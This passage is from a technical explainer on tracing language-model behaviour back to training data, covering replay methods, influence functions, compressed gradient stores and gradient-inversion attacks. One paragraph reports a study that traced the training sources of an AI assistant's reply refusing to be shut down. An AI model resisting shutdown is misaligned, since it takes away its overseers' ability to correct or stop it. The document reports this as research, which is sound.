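Lee and colleagues then limited the size of this gradient during the backward calculation, leaving the training itself unchanged. This made all the scores finite, but their LDS was only 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another, neither of which they could distinguish from chance. Each test used only 12 removed groups, so it could have missed a moderate correlation, but it was very unlikely to miss one as high as the 0.97 that Ilyas and Engstrom found for Gemma.

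Short windows worked much better. Starting from four checkpoints of the larger model, Lee and colleagues trained for another 100 steps and scored only the data used in those steps. They then retrained from the same checkpoint 48 times per window, each time leaving out 1% of the data. With eight held-out problems as queries, the median LDS was 0.99 in three windows and 0.86 in the other, where the model was just beginning to solve the test problems. With the smaller model and batches of 256 sequences, the median LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 for 100-step windows, 0.28 for 200 steps and −0.08 for 400 steps.

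A score for a window of training measures an example's effect on the model at the end of that window. The larger model trained for 91,553 steps, so the effect of an example that scores high in a window ending at step 1,610 could still fade or grow over almost 90,000 more steps. Tracking the effect through those steps would require the full calculation that failed. This problem doesn't arise for a window that covers the last steps before release, because the model at its end is the one people use.

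These windows weren't parts of the original run, either. Lee and colleagues trained on text the model hadn't reached yet, with a constant learning rate and 512 sequences per batch instead of 64. When they tried batches of 64 with the smaller model, the LDS was 0.08, but that window also had more steps, so the batch size may not explain the low score. An investigator would have to score the steps the original run took, and this experiment gives little assurance that scoring them would work.

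A developer also can't avoid the problem by tracing a cheaper copy of the run. Lee and colleagues scored the influence of the same blocks of text under different seeds, batch sizes and optimizers, and the correlations between the rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Patterns for whole types of data were more stable. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were more than twice as common in both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks as in the data overall. In a separate test, the model solved none of the 200 problems after all the worked examples were removed, compared with 148 after a random removal of the same size. This is probably partly because the worked examples had the same format as the test.

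Quirke and colleagues had more success with a longer stretch of fine-tuning. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, most of them about biosecurity, and used MAGIC to find the tokens that most improved its score on a biosecurity test. Removing the top 10% and retraining raised the loss on that test by 0.062, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003. The run had about 1,000 steps, well beyond the length at which Lee and colleagues' windows failed. Its peak learning rate was a twentieth of theirs, which may be why it worked, given Deng and colleagues' findings about learning rates. The removal test is also easier to pass because it only compares the top tenth with a random tenth.

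### Choosing a smooth recipe before training

MAGIC also requires a smooth training recipe, in which doubling a small change to an example's weight roughly doubles the resulting change in the query's loss. Many standard recipes aren't smooth, and Engstrom and colleagues found that differentiating through them often gave infinite values.

Changing the batch size and network width, moving the normalization layers and scaling down the final output made ResNet-9's training smoother. Training recipes were compared by running each one three times with slightly different data and checking whether the parameters kept moving in the same direction. The smoothest recipes were nearly as accurate as the best ones.

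One cause of trouble with Adam and AdamW is the square root of v in the update, because its slope, 1/(2√v), becomes very large when v is close to zero. Adding a small constant inside the root limits the slope but also changes the training. In one of Lee and colleagues' short windows, the scores weren't finite without the constant, while a constant of 10⁻⁶ gave an LDS of 0.96. In full training runs, constants of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² made the scores useless because the model never learned the arithmetic. It solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 189 under the ordinary recipe.

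A developer therefore has to choose a smooth recipe before training. If the recipe turns out not to be smooth, the developer can train a new model with a better one, but the resulting influence scores will apply only to the new model. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training normally for a few hundred steps and calculating influence only from that point. They found that this was enough to make the rest of training smooth. The scores then leave out what the model learned in those first steps.

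### Answering many questions at once

MAGIC needs a separate replay for each query, so 500 queries would normally take 500 replays. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of replays by combining queries. Differentiation is linear, so a replay that starts from the sum of two queries' gradients gives each training example the sum of its two scores. If an example scores 5 for the sum and 3 for the first query, it must score 2 for the second.

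That alone doesn't reduce the number of replays, because separating 500 queries exactly can still take 500 combinations. But the queries' lists of scores often resemble one another. If all 500 lists were mixtures of the same 50 lists, 50 well-chosen replays would be enough to recover them. Chen and colleagues estimate each list as the closest mixture of the lists they measured. Finding that mixture takes one additional forward pass through the training run for each replay.

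MAGE and SPELL are two ways to choose the combinations. MAGE is designed to get the scores right in absolute terms, so queries with large scores count for more. It selects the combinations in which the query gradients have the most in common. SPELL counts every query equally, which suits an LDS test, and updates its choices as it learns how large each query's scores are.

Chen and colleagues tested both on ResNet-9 and on a language model with 92 million parameters, which they fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories. With 500 queries and 1% of the training data removed, the average LDS was:

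| Method and number of replays | ResNet-9 | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| SPELL, 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| SPELL, 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGE, 100 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| MAGIC, 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

SPELL used a tenth as many replays as MAGIC and kept less than two-fifths of its accuracy. That trade-off could be worthwhile for a developer surveying hundreds of behaviours to see which kinds of data matter. For a dispute about three responses, three full replays would be far more accurate than a share of 50 combined replays.

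Often the investigator needs only one query. Someone who wants to know why a model writes insecure code can average the loss over a hundred insecure programs and run MAGIC once on that average, much as Quirke and colleagues did with their biosecurity questions. If no standard set of insecure programs exists, the investigator can use their library to have the model write several answers to the same prompts, have an AI judge score how insecure each answer is, and build a differentiable loss from the scores.

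## Estimating influence afterwards from the final model and the kept data

Without exact replay or earlier checkpoints, an investigator may have only the final parameters and the training data. Influence functions use just these two to estimate the effect of removing an example. They assume that training ended at a minimum of the loss, where the parameters depend on the data but not on the path that training took, so the calculation doesn't need logs of the data order, random seeds or earlier checkpoints.

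### The formula and a small example

Suppose a model has N training examples, and its parameters minimise the average loss over all of them. At a minimum, the average gradient is zero. Removing an example with gradient g takes away its share of that average, which leaves a gradient of −g/N. The parameters then move by some amount δ to a new minimum. As in unrolling, a small move changes the gradient by about H·δ, where H is now the curvature of the average loss, so the gradient returns to zero when H·δ = g/N. Solving for δ and multiplying by the query's gradient q gives the influence:

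```
δ ≈ H⁻¹·g / N
influence ≈ q·H⁻¹·g / N
```

As before, a positive result means the query's loss would rise without the example. Dividing by the curvature gives more weight to directions in which the rest of the data barely constrains the parameters, because a small push moves the parameters further there.

Suppose a regression predicts y as w·x, with one parameter, w, and the loss ½(y − w·x)². The four training examples (x, y) are (1, 2), (1, 4), (2, 3) and (2, 4). The best fit is w = 2, and the curvature is the average of x², which is 2.5. For the example (1, 4), the model predicts 2, so the gradient is −2, and the formula estimates that removing the example changes w by δ = −2/(2.5 × 4) = −0.2. Refitting without it lowers w by 0.22. For the query (1, 7), the gradient is −5, so the predicted rise in its loss is −5 × −0.2 = 1.0, compared with an actual rise of 1.14.

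The formula is less accurate for (2, 3). It predicts that removing this example will raise w by 0.2, but refitting without it raises w by 0.33. The example supplies 4 of the 10 units of total curvature, and the formula still uses all 10. With millions of examples this error is usually tiny, because few examples supply much of the total.

### Approximating the curvature

Inverting the curvature matrix is the hard part for a neural network. Even the part of the matrix for one layer of GPT-2, with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, has 5.6 trillion entries. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues avoided the exact inversion by using an approximation called EK-FAC, and applied the formula to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model in earlier applications had 300 million.

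EK-FAC uses the fact that, for each token, a layer's gradient is the product of two vectors, the layer's inputs and the gradient at its outputs. It first treats the two as statistically independent and ignores interactions between layers. This lets it approximate the layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices, one for how the inputs vary together and one for how the output gradients do. For the GPT-2 layer, these have about 10 million entries in total. EK-FAC then finds the main directions of the matrices' product and measures the actual size of the gradients along each one, which corrects part of the error from assuming independence.

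Away from a minimum, the curvature can be zero or negative in some directions, and the formula then fails. Grosse and colleagues therefore used the Gauss-Newton approximation, whose curvature is never negative, and added a small damping constant λ to the curvature in every direction.

EK-FAC stores no training gradients, so it has to recompute them all for every batch of queries. Grosse and colleagues shared that computation among dozens of queries at a time, but could still search only a fraction of the pretraining data. They also included only the weights of the multilayer perceptrons, not those of the attention layers.

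### Compressing the gradients

Saving the gradients would avoid the repeated work, but each one is as large as the model. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoGra, which computes a compressed version of each gradient once and writes it to disk. A later query needs only its own gradient and a search through the stored ones.

The usual way to compress a gradient is random projection, which multiplies it by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers that roughly preserves dot products. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a matrix that shortens the gradient to about 4,000 numbers would take up 128 terabytes. LoGra shrinks each layer's inputs and output gradients separately and then multiplies the two short vectors together, without building the full gradient. Its matrices take up about 1 gigabyte.

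Choe and colleagues used LoGra with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a billion tokens of web text. At their measured speed, building the store takes about 59 hours on one A100 GPU. The store takes up 3.5 terabytes, or 3,500 bytes per token. Comparing 256 queries with the whole collection would then take under two hours, while EK-FAC would take 11,300 hours. They assumed but could not confirm that Llama 3 had trained on most of this text. Like TracIn, the formula gives scores even to documents that the model never saw.

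Choe and colleagues argue that projection does little harm because damping already discards much of the same information. Damping multiplies the contribution of a direction with curvature σ by σ/(σ + λ), so a direction whose curvature is a tenth of λ keeps only 9% of its contribution. This supports keeping the high-curvature directions, but a random projection doesn't select them. A version of LoGra that does select them was more accurate on two image classifiers but did poorly on GPT-2, so Choe and colleagues used random projections for the large models. Their retraining tests on small models are better evidence that projection does little harm, since LoGra was only slightly less accurate than EK-FAC.

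Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched an entire pretraining set with a method called TrackStar. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a web collection of 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. TrackStar stored 65,536 numbers for each passage in an 87-terabyte index. Storing full gradients at two bytes per number would have taken almost 6 exabytes.

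TrackStar first divides each entry of a gradient by √v, where v is the optimizer's running average of squared gradients. This stops parameters whose gradients are usually large from dominating the score. It then projects the result as LoGra does, adjusts it for curvature, and scales it to length 1. The curvature estimate includes gradients from queries of the same kind, which reduces the weight of wording they share, such as "is located in the following country". Scaling to length 1 mattered most in Chang and colleagues' tests. Without it, the search often returned long, irrelevant passages, because these tend to have large gradients.

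The last optimizer state added very little when Chang and colleagues measured its effect with a tail-patch test. This test involves training the final model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recording how much the probability of the query's answer rises. With scaling and an ordinary curvature adjustment already in place, adding √v increased the average gain only from 0.85 to 0.87 percentage points. A developer who has deleted the optimizer state can also re-estimate v from the training data.

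*LoRIF* reduces the size of the store further. For the GPT-2 layer above, LoGra might keep a grid of 96 by 384 numbers, or 36,864, per example. LoRIF can start from a finer grid of 192 by 768 and approximate it as one column multiplied by one row, which requires storing 960 numbers. It also simplifies the curvature by keeping only the directions in which the stored gradients vary most.

LoRIF reduced storage by a factor of 2.3 to 20, with a small loss of quality at the largest reduction. For Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model and 2.2 million fine-tuning examples, it cut the store from 1.76 terabytes to 87 gigabytes, while the tail-patch gain fell from 0.55 to 0.50 points. With a 695-gigabyte store, the gain was 0.99 points. For Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, LoRIF scored higher than LoGra with less than a fifth of the storage.

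| Method | Largest model | Training data searched | Stored gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 52 billion parameters | Part of the pretraining data | None |
| LoGra | 8 billion | 1 billion tokens of web text | 3.5 TB |
| TrackStar | 8 billion | All 160 billion tokens | 87 TB |
| LoRIF | 70 billion | 3.8 million fine-tuning examples | 0.36 to 1.4 TB |

### The cost of another pass through the data

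Shrinking the store doesn't reduce the computation needed to produce the gradients. Preparing the Apertus store took 186 to 200 hours on two H200 GPUs, even though *LoRIF* used only fine-tuning examples and cut each one to 512 tokens. *LoRIF* warns that for a model trained on its data only once or a few times, a single pass to collect gradients can take about as much computation as the training did. Saving gradients during training would avoid much of this work.

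Faster software helps somewhat. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that averages 3.2 times the speed of the fastest competing one. For each layer and operation, the library either builds the full gradient or works with its two factors, whichever needs less arithmetic. On four H200 GPUs, its version of EK-FAC processed 512-token sequences at 337 per second for a model with half a billion parameters, 84 per second for one with 7 billion and 5.6 per second for one with 110 billion. For the largest model, a billion tokens would take about four days.

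The 110-billion-parameter runs were speed tests. Each scored 512 training sequences against four queries, which shows that the calculation fits on four GPUs, but not that it finds the right documents. The largest model tested for accuracy had 7 billion parameters.

One can also search the training data without computing its gradients. Because the curvature matrix is symmetric, q·H⁻¹·g equals g·H⁻¹·q, so to a first approximation an example's effect on the query is the same as the query's effect on the example. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues use this symmetry in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026). They take a text the model wrote and train one copy of the model for ten steps to make the text more likely, and another for ten steps to make it less likely. They then measure the loss of every training example under both copies and rank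 the examples by the difference.

This takes two passes through the corpus for every query, but each pass only computes losses, which requires less computation than gradients. To check the rankings, Berdoz and colleagues trained a small model on 2 million tokens of old books, removed the 20, 50 or 100 highest-ranked examples, and retrained it. The loss on the generated text rose more than when they removed examples chosen by TrackStar or by two text-search methods. The evidence is limited because they tested only four texts and left out TrackStar's query-specific adjustment.

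### Training that never reached a minimum

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss and that there is only one. Large language models generally meet neither condition. Developers stop training while the loss is still falling, and many different parameter settings can fit the data equally well.

Grosse and colleagues accept this objection and reinterpret the result. With damping and the Gauss-Newton approximation, the formula describes a small adjustment to the finished model that raises the loss on one example, while a penalty keeps the parameters and the model's other outputs close to their present values. The formula approximates how this adjustment would change the query's loss. Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against this adjustment instead of against retraining. They expect the method to miss larger changes during training, such as the formation of complex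 circuits inside the network.

But an investigator usually wants to know whether the model would have learned the behaviour at all without a suspicious file. If the file started a learning process that later data completed, a small adjustment at the end of training could leave the behaviour almost unchanged.

The formula's score also doesn't depend on when the run used an example. Two identical copies have the same gradient at the final parameters, so they always get the same score. If the earlier toy model, whose parameter moves halfway toward each number it receives, is trained on the sequence 4, 0, 2 twice, the formula estimates that removing either 4 would lower the parameter's final value by 0.39. Removing the first 4 would actually lower it by 0.06, and removing the second would lower it by 0.31.

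The estimate can even fall when the true effect rises. When the toy model trains once on 4, 0, 2, in that order, the formula gives the 4 an effect of 0.83, while the true effect is 0.5. If the 4 comes last, the formula gives 0.5, while the true effect is 1.5. The estimate falls because the parameter has just moved toward the 4, which makes the 4's gradient smaller.

Something similar may happen in real models. Chang and colleagues found that fewer of the top passages stated the fact when it was among the most common, appearing at least 10,000 times in C4, than when it was moderately common. Ambiguous questions explain part of this. The researchers suggest that the model may also have learned the most common facts early, so their gradients were small by the end of training.

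A method can have all these faults and still rank examples usefully. Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested this on three models, which they trained further on 512 short sequences of Wikipedia text. They replayed the run 50 times, leaving out one sequence each time, and compared the changes in loss on 64 queries with each method's scores. The table gives the average rank correlations. For comparison, it includes AdamW-influence, the method that follows the optimizer through the run. The version tested uses a random selection of the parameters.

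| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| EK-FAC | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| TrackStar | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

EK-FAC and TrackStar did far better than chance in all three models. But the runs lasted only 16 updates at a low learning rate, so the final model stayed close to the model at every earlier step, which suits methods that use only the final parameters. Both methods scored lower in Quirke and colleagues' test on GPT-2, far below MAGIC.

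AdamW-influence had the advantage of the optimizer's averages from every step, which the last optimizer state can't replace.

A correlation of 0.4 is too low to tell which of two files mattered more, but it can make a search much shorter. An investigator with ten million suspect files could rank them, take the top few thousand, and test the effect of removing them as a group, if the records or the budget allow retraining. Even if removing the group has no effect, files further down the list may still have mattered.

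### Influential passages that don't state the fact

Chang and colleagues tested the common expectation that attribution works like a citation, leading from a model's answer back to the page that contains it. Using 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located, they compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.

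BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact. In searches of all of C4, BM25's top ten results included such a passage for 84.5% of the facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. But one more training step on a TrackStar passage raised the probability of the right answer by 2.11 percentage points on average, compared with 0.83 for a BM25 passage. In a separate search of Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices produced a larger gain (0.90 points) than even sentences already labelled as stating the fact (0.52 points).

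Many of the passages TrackStar retrieved support the answer indirectly. When the question was about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam. When the question was about the city where Alemayehu Shumye died (Addis Ababa), the top passage was about a political scientist with the same first name. The model's answer may have been a guess based on the name. Other results were irrelevant. When the question was about the city where Cadillac was founded, the top passage advertised a podcast about games and comics.

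The tail-patch test probably exaggerates the gap between stating a fact and influencing the answer. It measures how a finished model changes when it is trained on a page once more. If the model already learned a fact from that page, the extra training may have little effect. Gradients at the final parameters have the same weakness, so the test tends to favour methods based on them. Removing the pages and retraining would measure the gap directly, but doing so for an 8-billion-parameter model would have taken too much compute for Chang and colleagues.

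The gap also shrank as models grew and trained on more data, and TrackStar's top results more often contained the fact. Grosse and colleagues saw a related change when they looked for the sources of a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a lonely computer pleads with its crew to stay.

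They also found that a training passage had a noticeable influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. When the order was reversed, the influence fell almost to zero. A page can therefore contain the right information and still have little influence on the model's answer to a particular question.

A text search is the better way for the novelist to find passages that match the model's output, and a low influence score isn't evidence that the company didn't copy her book. But a text search could miss the files the investigator is looking for, because a planted file can train a behaviour into the model without containing that behaviour.

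### How far the methods agree

Even without retraining, it would be somewhat reassuring if different methods picked out the same documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned language models with up to 8 billion parameters. The methods use gradients, the model's internal states, a separate text-embedding model, or shared words. For each model, every method scored the same 1,000 training documents.

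Methods from different families ranked the documents very differently, and the correlation between gradient methods and text embeddings was negligible. Methods from the same family usually agreed more, but only moderately. The pattern was similar across models and datasets, so it is unlikely to come from one unusual setup. Reading the results suggested that the families disagreed partly because word-overlap methods often matched documents that shared a prompt template, while gradient methods were more likely to group documents that called for a similar kind of answer.

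Schoenegger and Roth argue that one method can still be a useful substitute for another when the correlation between them is low. They tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two random documents another method would rank higher. Within a family, predictions were often right more than 75% of the time, even for some methods whose full rankings had almost no correlation on average. They suggest this explains why methods with different rankings can perform equally well in practice.

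This is weaker support than it sounds. If two rankings agree on 75% of pairs for a query, their Kendall rank correlation must be 0.5, because it equals the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree. Both results can hold because the test fits a separate weight for each query, and a negative weight reverses the ranking. High accuracy therefore means that the scores contain related information. To use one method in place of another, an investigator would also need to know when to reverse the ranking, which requires some scores from the method they were trying to avoid.

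Across families, results rarely exceeded 65% even on this lenient test. Schoenegger and Roth recommend choosing both methods from the same family when using one that needs little compute to shortlist documents for one that needs more. They also warn that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report only the one that supports their claim. In a dispute, both sides should therefore agree on the method before anyone sees the scores.

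## Saving compressed gradients during training

LoGra, TrackStar and LoRIF all need an extra pass through the training data after the run ends. But training already computes the quantities needed to calculate each example's gradient, then discards them at the end of each step. A developer can avoid the extra pass by compressing and saving each gradient before the step ends. The saved gradients also reflect the model as it was when it learned from each example, which can't be recovered from the final parameters.

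### How a layer's gradient splits in two

Standard training only computes the combined gradient of a batch, but the parts of each example's own gradient exist for a moment. A linear layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix. On the way back through the network, software computes the layer's output error e, which gives how fast the loss would rise if each output increased slightly. For one token, the gradient of the weights is every output error multiplied by every input, and a sequence's gradient is the sum over its tokens:

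```
gradient of one sequence = e₁·x₁ᵀ + e₂·x₂ᵀ + e₃·x₃ᵀ + ...
```

If x is (1, 2) and e is (3, −1), the token's gradient is a grid with the rows (3, 6) and (−1, −2). The individual examples' gradients are lost only when the software adds up these grids for the whole batch.

Saving the inputs and errors themselves wouldn't save space for long texts. In the GPT-2 layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the full gradient has 2.4 million numbers, while the inputs and errors of a 1,024-token window have 3.9 million. The program therefore shrinks both first, as LoGra does, multiplying each error by a small random matrix P and each input by another, Q:

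```
compressed gradient = (P·e₁)·(Q·x₁)ᵀ + (P·e₂)·(Q·x₂)ᵀ + ...
```

If P and Q each leave 32 numbers, the compressed gradient has 1,024 numbers, about 2,300 times fewer than the original.

Compression adds some error to every dot product between two gradients. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) calculates a limit on this error for the simpler case where one random matrix shrinks each whole gradient to 4,096 numbers. Among 100,000 examples, the error should stay below 21% of the product of the two gradients' lengths. A typical error would be closer to 2%, but with millions of examples, a few irrelevant ones will score high by chance.

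### The cost of saving them

Nautiyal's program runs alongside an ordinary training loop. It collects each layer's inputs and output errors, builds the compressed gradients on the GPU, and adds up the statistics for a curvature adjustment like EK-FAC's. Fine-tuning Pythia-1B with LoRA took 2.6% longer with the program running. LogIX, the library for LoGra, added 10.7% when Nautiyal ran it during training. For Pythia-6.9B, the increases rose to 11.3% and 27.0%, and Nautiyal couldn't explain why.

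These figures may not hold for pretraining. The Pythia-1B runs had 200 steps of eight short sequences on one GPU, and the program kept only an 8-by-8 grid per layer. It also held all the compressed gradients in GPU memory until the end, which works for 1,600 examples but not for hundreds of millions. Wang and colleagues, who also use saved gradients in their work on trajectory-specific influence, suggest having a separate process write the gradients to disk in bulk while the GPU continues training.

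Nautiyal measured accuracy on a much smaller transformer, where the program's LDS was 0.641 and LogIX's best was 0.639. On Pythia-160M, no method scored above 0.07, which is too low to distinguish from noise. The models in the speed tests were too large to retrain hundreds of times, so the scores for those models remain unchecked.

### Carrying each gradient forward to the final model

A gradient saved at step 5,000 describes how the example changed the model at that step, but later training may have undone the change. Wang and colleagues account for this with data value embeddings. They start from the unrolled formula, in which only the last multiplication, by the query's gradient, involves the query. A developer can therefore do the other multiplications in advance and store the result as one vector per example.

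The factors depend on the curvature at each step. Wang and colleagues approximate a batch's curvature by multiplying each example's gradient by itself, g·gᵀ, and adding up the results. The calculation then needs only the saved gradients and the learning rates. It begins at the last training step with a matrix M set to zero, and does two things at each step before moving back to the previous one:

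```
embedding = η · (g − M·g)            for each example in the batch
M ← M + sum of embedding·gᵀ          over the same batch
```

Here η includes the division by the batch size. M is a running record of how much of a push in each direction later training will cancel. When a query arrives, the developer computes its gradient q at the final parameters and compresses it with the same matrices. Each example's estimated influence is the dot product of the compressed q and the example's embedding.

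Suppose a model has one parameter, the learning rate is 0.1, and three steps use one example each, with gradients 2, 1 and 2. The calculation runs from the bottom of the training run to the top:

| Step | Gradient | Embedding | M afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 × (1 − 0.4 × 1) = 0.06 | 0.4 + 0.06 × 1 = 0.46 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 × (2 − 0.46 × 2) = 0.108 | Not needed |

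The examples at steps 1 and 3 changed the model by the same amount, but later training cancelled almost half of the step-1 change. For a query with gradient 5, the method predicts that removing the step-1 example would raise the loss by 0.54 and removing the step-3 example would raise it by 1.0.

The curvature approximation can be very inaccurate for single examples. In the earlier toy model, which moves halfway toward each number it receives, the true curvature is always 1. With the order 4, 0, 2, the squared gradients are 16, 4 and 1. With these in place of the true curvature, the method would predict that removing the 4 raises the final parameter by 1, when it actually lowers it by 0.5. Wang and colleagues justify the approximation for the cross-entropy loss of language models, not for squared distances like the one used here. Even for cross-entropy loss, the approximation leaves out part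 of the curvature.

For Pythia-410M, trained on 1% of the Pile, a large public collection of text, the embeddings took up 171 gigabytes, compared with 170 for LoGra. At that rate, the whole Pile would need about 17 terabytes. In the storing step, the method processed 668 examples per second, about 16 times LoGra's 42. LoGra has to run the full model on every example again, while the backward calculation handles only compressed vectors and needs 0.84 gigabytes of GPU memory instead of 63.6.

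The comparison appears to assume that saving the gradients during training adds no overhead, but Nautiyal's measurements suggest it adds a little. Both methods answer queries at the same speed, comparing each query with 640 stored examples per second, or a million in about 26 minutes.

For long runs, Wang and colleagues split the training into segments, work backward through all of them at once, and save one matrix per segment to join the results. The method also gives each example's influence on the checkpoints between segments. In the Pythia run, average influence on the final model was very high for data from roughly the first 2,000 steps, stayed low for a long stretch, and then rose toward the end.

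### How accurate the stored vectors are

Wang and colleagues compared their scores with retraining only on small image classifiers. They used a tenth of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and left out 100 images one at a time. For a small convolutional network, the rank correlation was 0.82 when they left an image out of one pass through the data, and 0.68 when they left it out of all ten. The MNIST results are weak evidence that the Pythia scores are accurate, because they trained the classifiers with plain gradient descent and didn't compress the gradients, but trained the language models with AdamW and saved compressed gradients for the linear layers only.

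Deng and colleagues provide the missing test. They compared this method, which assumes plain gradient descent, with AdamW-influence. For the language models, this method's correlations with retraining were little more than half as high as AdamW-influence's. But AdamW-influence needs both of the optimizer's running averages at every step.

A store of compressed gradients can supply only one of those averages, m. Because m is a weighted sum of past gradients, a developer could rebuild a compressed version of it from the store, provided the store covers every example and the log records any gradient clipping. The other average, v, is a weighted sum of the squares of each parameter's gradients. Compression mixes different parameters' gradients together, so the developer can't rebuild v from the store and would need to save it separately.

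### Scoring examples during the run

A developer who knows the query before training doesn't need to save gradients. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) introduced In-Run Data Shapley, which scores each example as the model trains on it. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides a group's winnings by giving each player the average of what they would add to every group they could join. Here the players are the examples in a batch, and the winnings are the fall in the query's loss at that training step.

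For a small enough step, the examples' effects simply add up, so each one's share is easy to calculate:

```
score at one step = η · (query's gradient · example's gradient)
```

Adding these scores over the run gives the same result as the step-by-step version of TracIn, so the total also leaves out how later training changes an example's effect. A more precise version includes interactions between examples in the same batch, so near-copies share the credit.

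Because each gradient is a product of errors and inputs, the program can compute the dot product without building either gradient. For two single tokens:

```
(e₁·x₁ᵀ) · (e₂·x₂ᵀ) = (e₁·e₂) × (x₁·x₂)
```

If the inputs are (1, 2) and (3, 1), their dot product is 5. If the errors are (2, 0) and (1, 4), their dot product is 2, so the dot product of the gradients is 5 × 2 = 10. For longer texts, the program adds up these products over all pairs of tokens. It appends the query to the training batch, so a single backward pass supplies the errors and inputs for both the query and the training examples.

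When Wang, Mittal and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the Pile, the simple version barely slowed training, and the more precise one about halved its speed. They used the Pile's validation text as the query and found that about 16% of the training passages had negative scores in the precise version. After they removed those passages and retrained, the model reached the same loss in about 25% fewer steps. This is a good use of the method because people training a model know beforehand that they want a low validation loss.

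The original method assumes plain gradient descent. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to Adam by holding the optimizer's earlier averages fixed and replacing the division by √v with a linear approximation. Training GPT-2 with this version ran at 95% of normal speed and used almost no extra memory.

They compared the scores with the measured effect of single Adam steps. The correlation was above 0.99 for their version and 0.84 for the original. Scores from separate runs with Adam and plain gradient descent had a correlation of only about 0.11, so a developer who trains with Adam can't get the scores from a run with a simpler optimizer. The 0.99 correlation is for an example's immediate effect, which is much easier to predict than the final model that training without the example would produce.

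### Questions that arrive after training

In-Run Data Shapley produces one number per example for each query, which takes up almost no space but is useless for other queries. Suppose two examples have the gradients (3, 1) and (3, −5), and the developer logs their dot products with a query whose gradient is (1, 0), so both score 3. If someone later asks about a behaviour whose gradient is (0, 1), the scores should be 1 and −5. The developer can compute these from saved gradients, but not from the two logged scores.

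The investigator's question usually arises after training. For example, developers wouldn't know to log scores for insecure code that follows a certain phrase until someone had noticed the phrase. Wang, Mittal and colleagues suggest approximating the scores from saved checkpoints in such cases, but this requires recomputing gradients for the training data and brings back the errors of using only a few checkpoints.

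Developers could combine the two kinds of record by logging scores for concerns they can list beforehand, such as biosecurity or insecure code, and keeping compressed gradients for everything else. Quirke and colleagues' library offers a similar choice after training. It can save gradients for later queries, or compare the training data with fixed queries and keep only the scores. The second option avoids storing gradients and the error from compressing them.

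Logging many more queries during training takes much more computation, because every query has to go through the model at every step. With batches of 500 windows, logging 500 queries of the same length would roughly double the work.

### What a store leaves out

A gradient store depends on several other records. The developer needs the final parameters to compute the query's gradient. To compress that gradient in the same way as the saved ones, the developer also needs the exact random matrices or the seed that generates them. Each saved gradient needs an identifier that an investigator can trace through the order log and lineage record to a document. Without it, the investigator could learn that some example mattered but couldn't identify the example.

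A developer who keeps only the data value embeddings and deletes the original gradients can't redo the calculation with a better method, because the embeddings already contain the effects of later training. Keeping both roughly doubles the storage. Liu and colleagues say that in their library, one attribution method can reuse gradients saved for another only if both need the same kind of gradient from the same checkpoints.

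If the developer fine-tunes the model later, the old embeddings describe each training example's influence on a version of the model that people no longer use. The developer can update the embeddings by saving gradients during fine-tuning too, calculating the joining matrix for that stage, and multiplying every old embedding by it. This works only if fine-tuning changes the same parameters as the earlier training.

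A store also can't produce the model that would have existed without an example. Testing its estimates still requires retraining or a replay.

### Whether stored gradients reveal the text

Saved gradients may reveal the documents they were computed from, so a developer who deletes a document but keeps its gradient, or who gives an auditor the gradient store instead of the corpus, may still expose the text. The evidence comes from research on federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model by sending gradients to a server while keeping their data private.

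*DAGER* (2024) presents an attack that recovers text from full gradients almost perfectly, for batches of up to 128 sequences on models including GPT-2 and Llama 2. It uses the split described above, in which the gradient of an attention layer is a sum of products of errors and inputs. The inputs must therefore lie in the space that the gradient spans. The attacker works out what input each token in the vocabulary would produce and checks whether it lies in that space. A wrong token's input almost never does, as long as the batch has fewer tokens than the layer's input has dimensions. The attacker then assembles the tokens that pass into sequences by repeating the check one layer higher.

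Adding noise to gradients gives limited protection against text recovery. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaces DAGER's yes-or-no check with a search for inputs close to the space. With noise that made DAGER fail almost completely, TIGER still scored above 70% on a measure of how many words the recovered text shares with the original. It also worked on gradients stored at lower precision.

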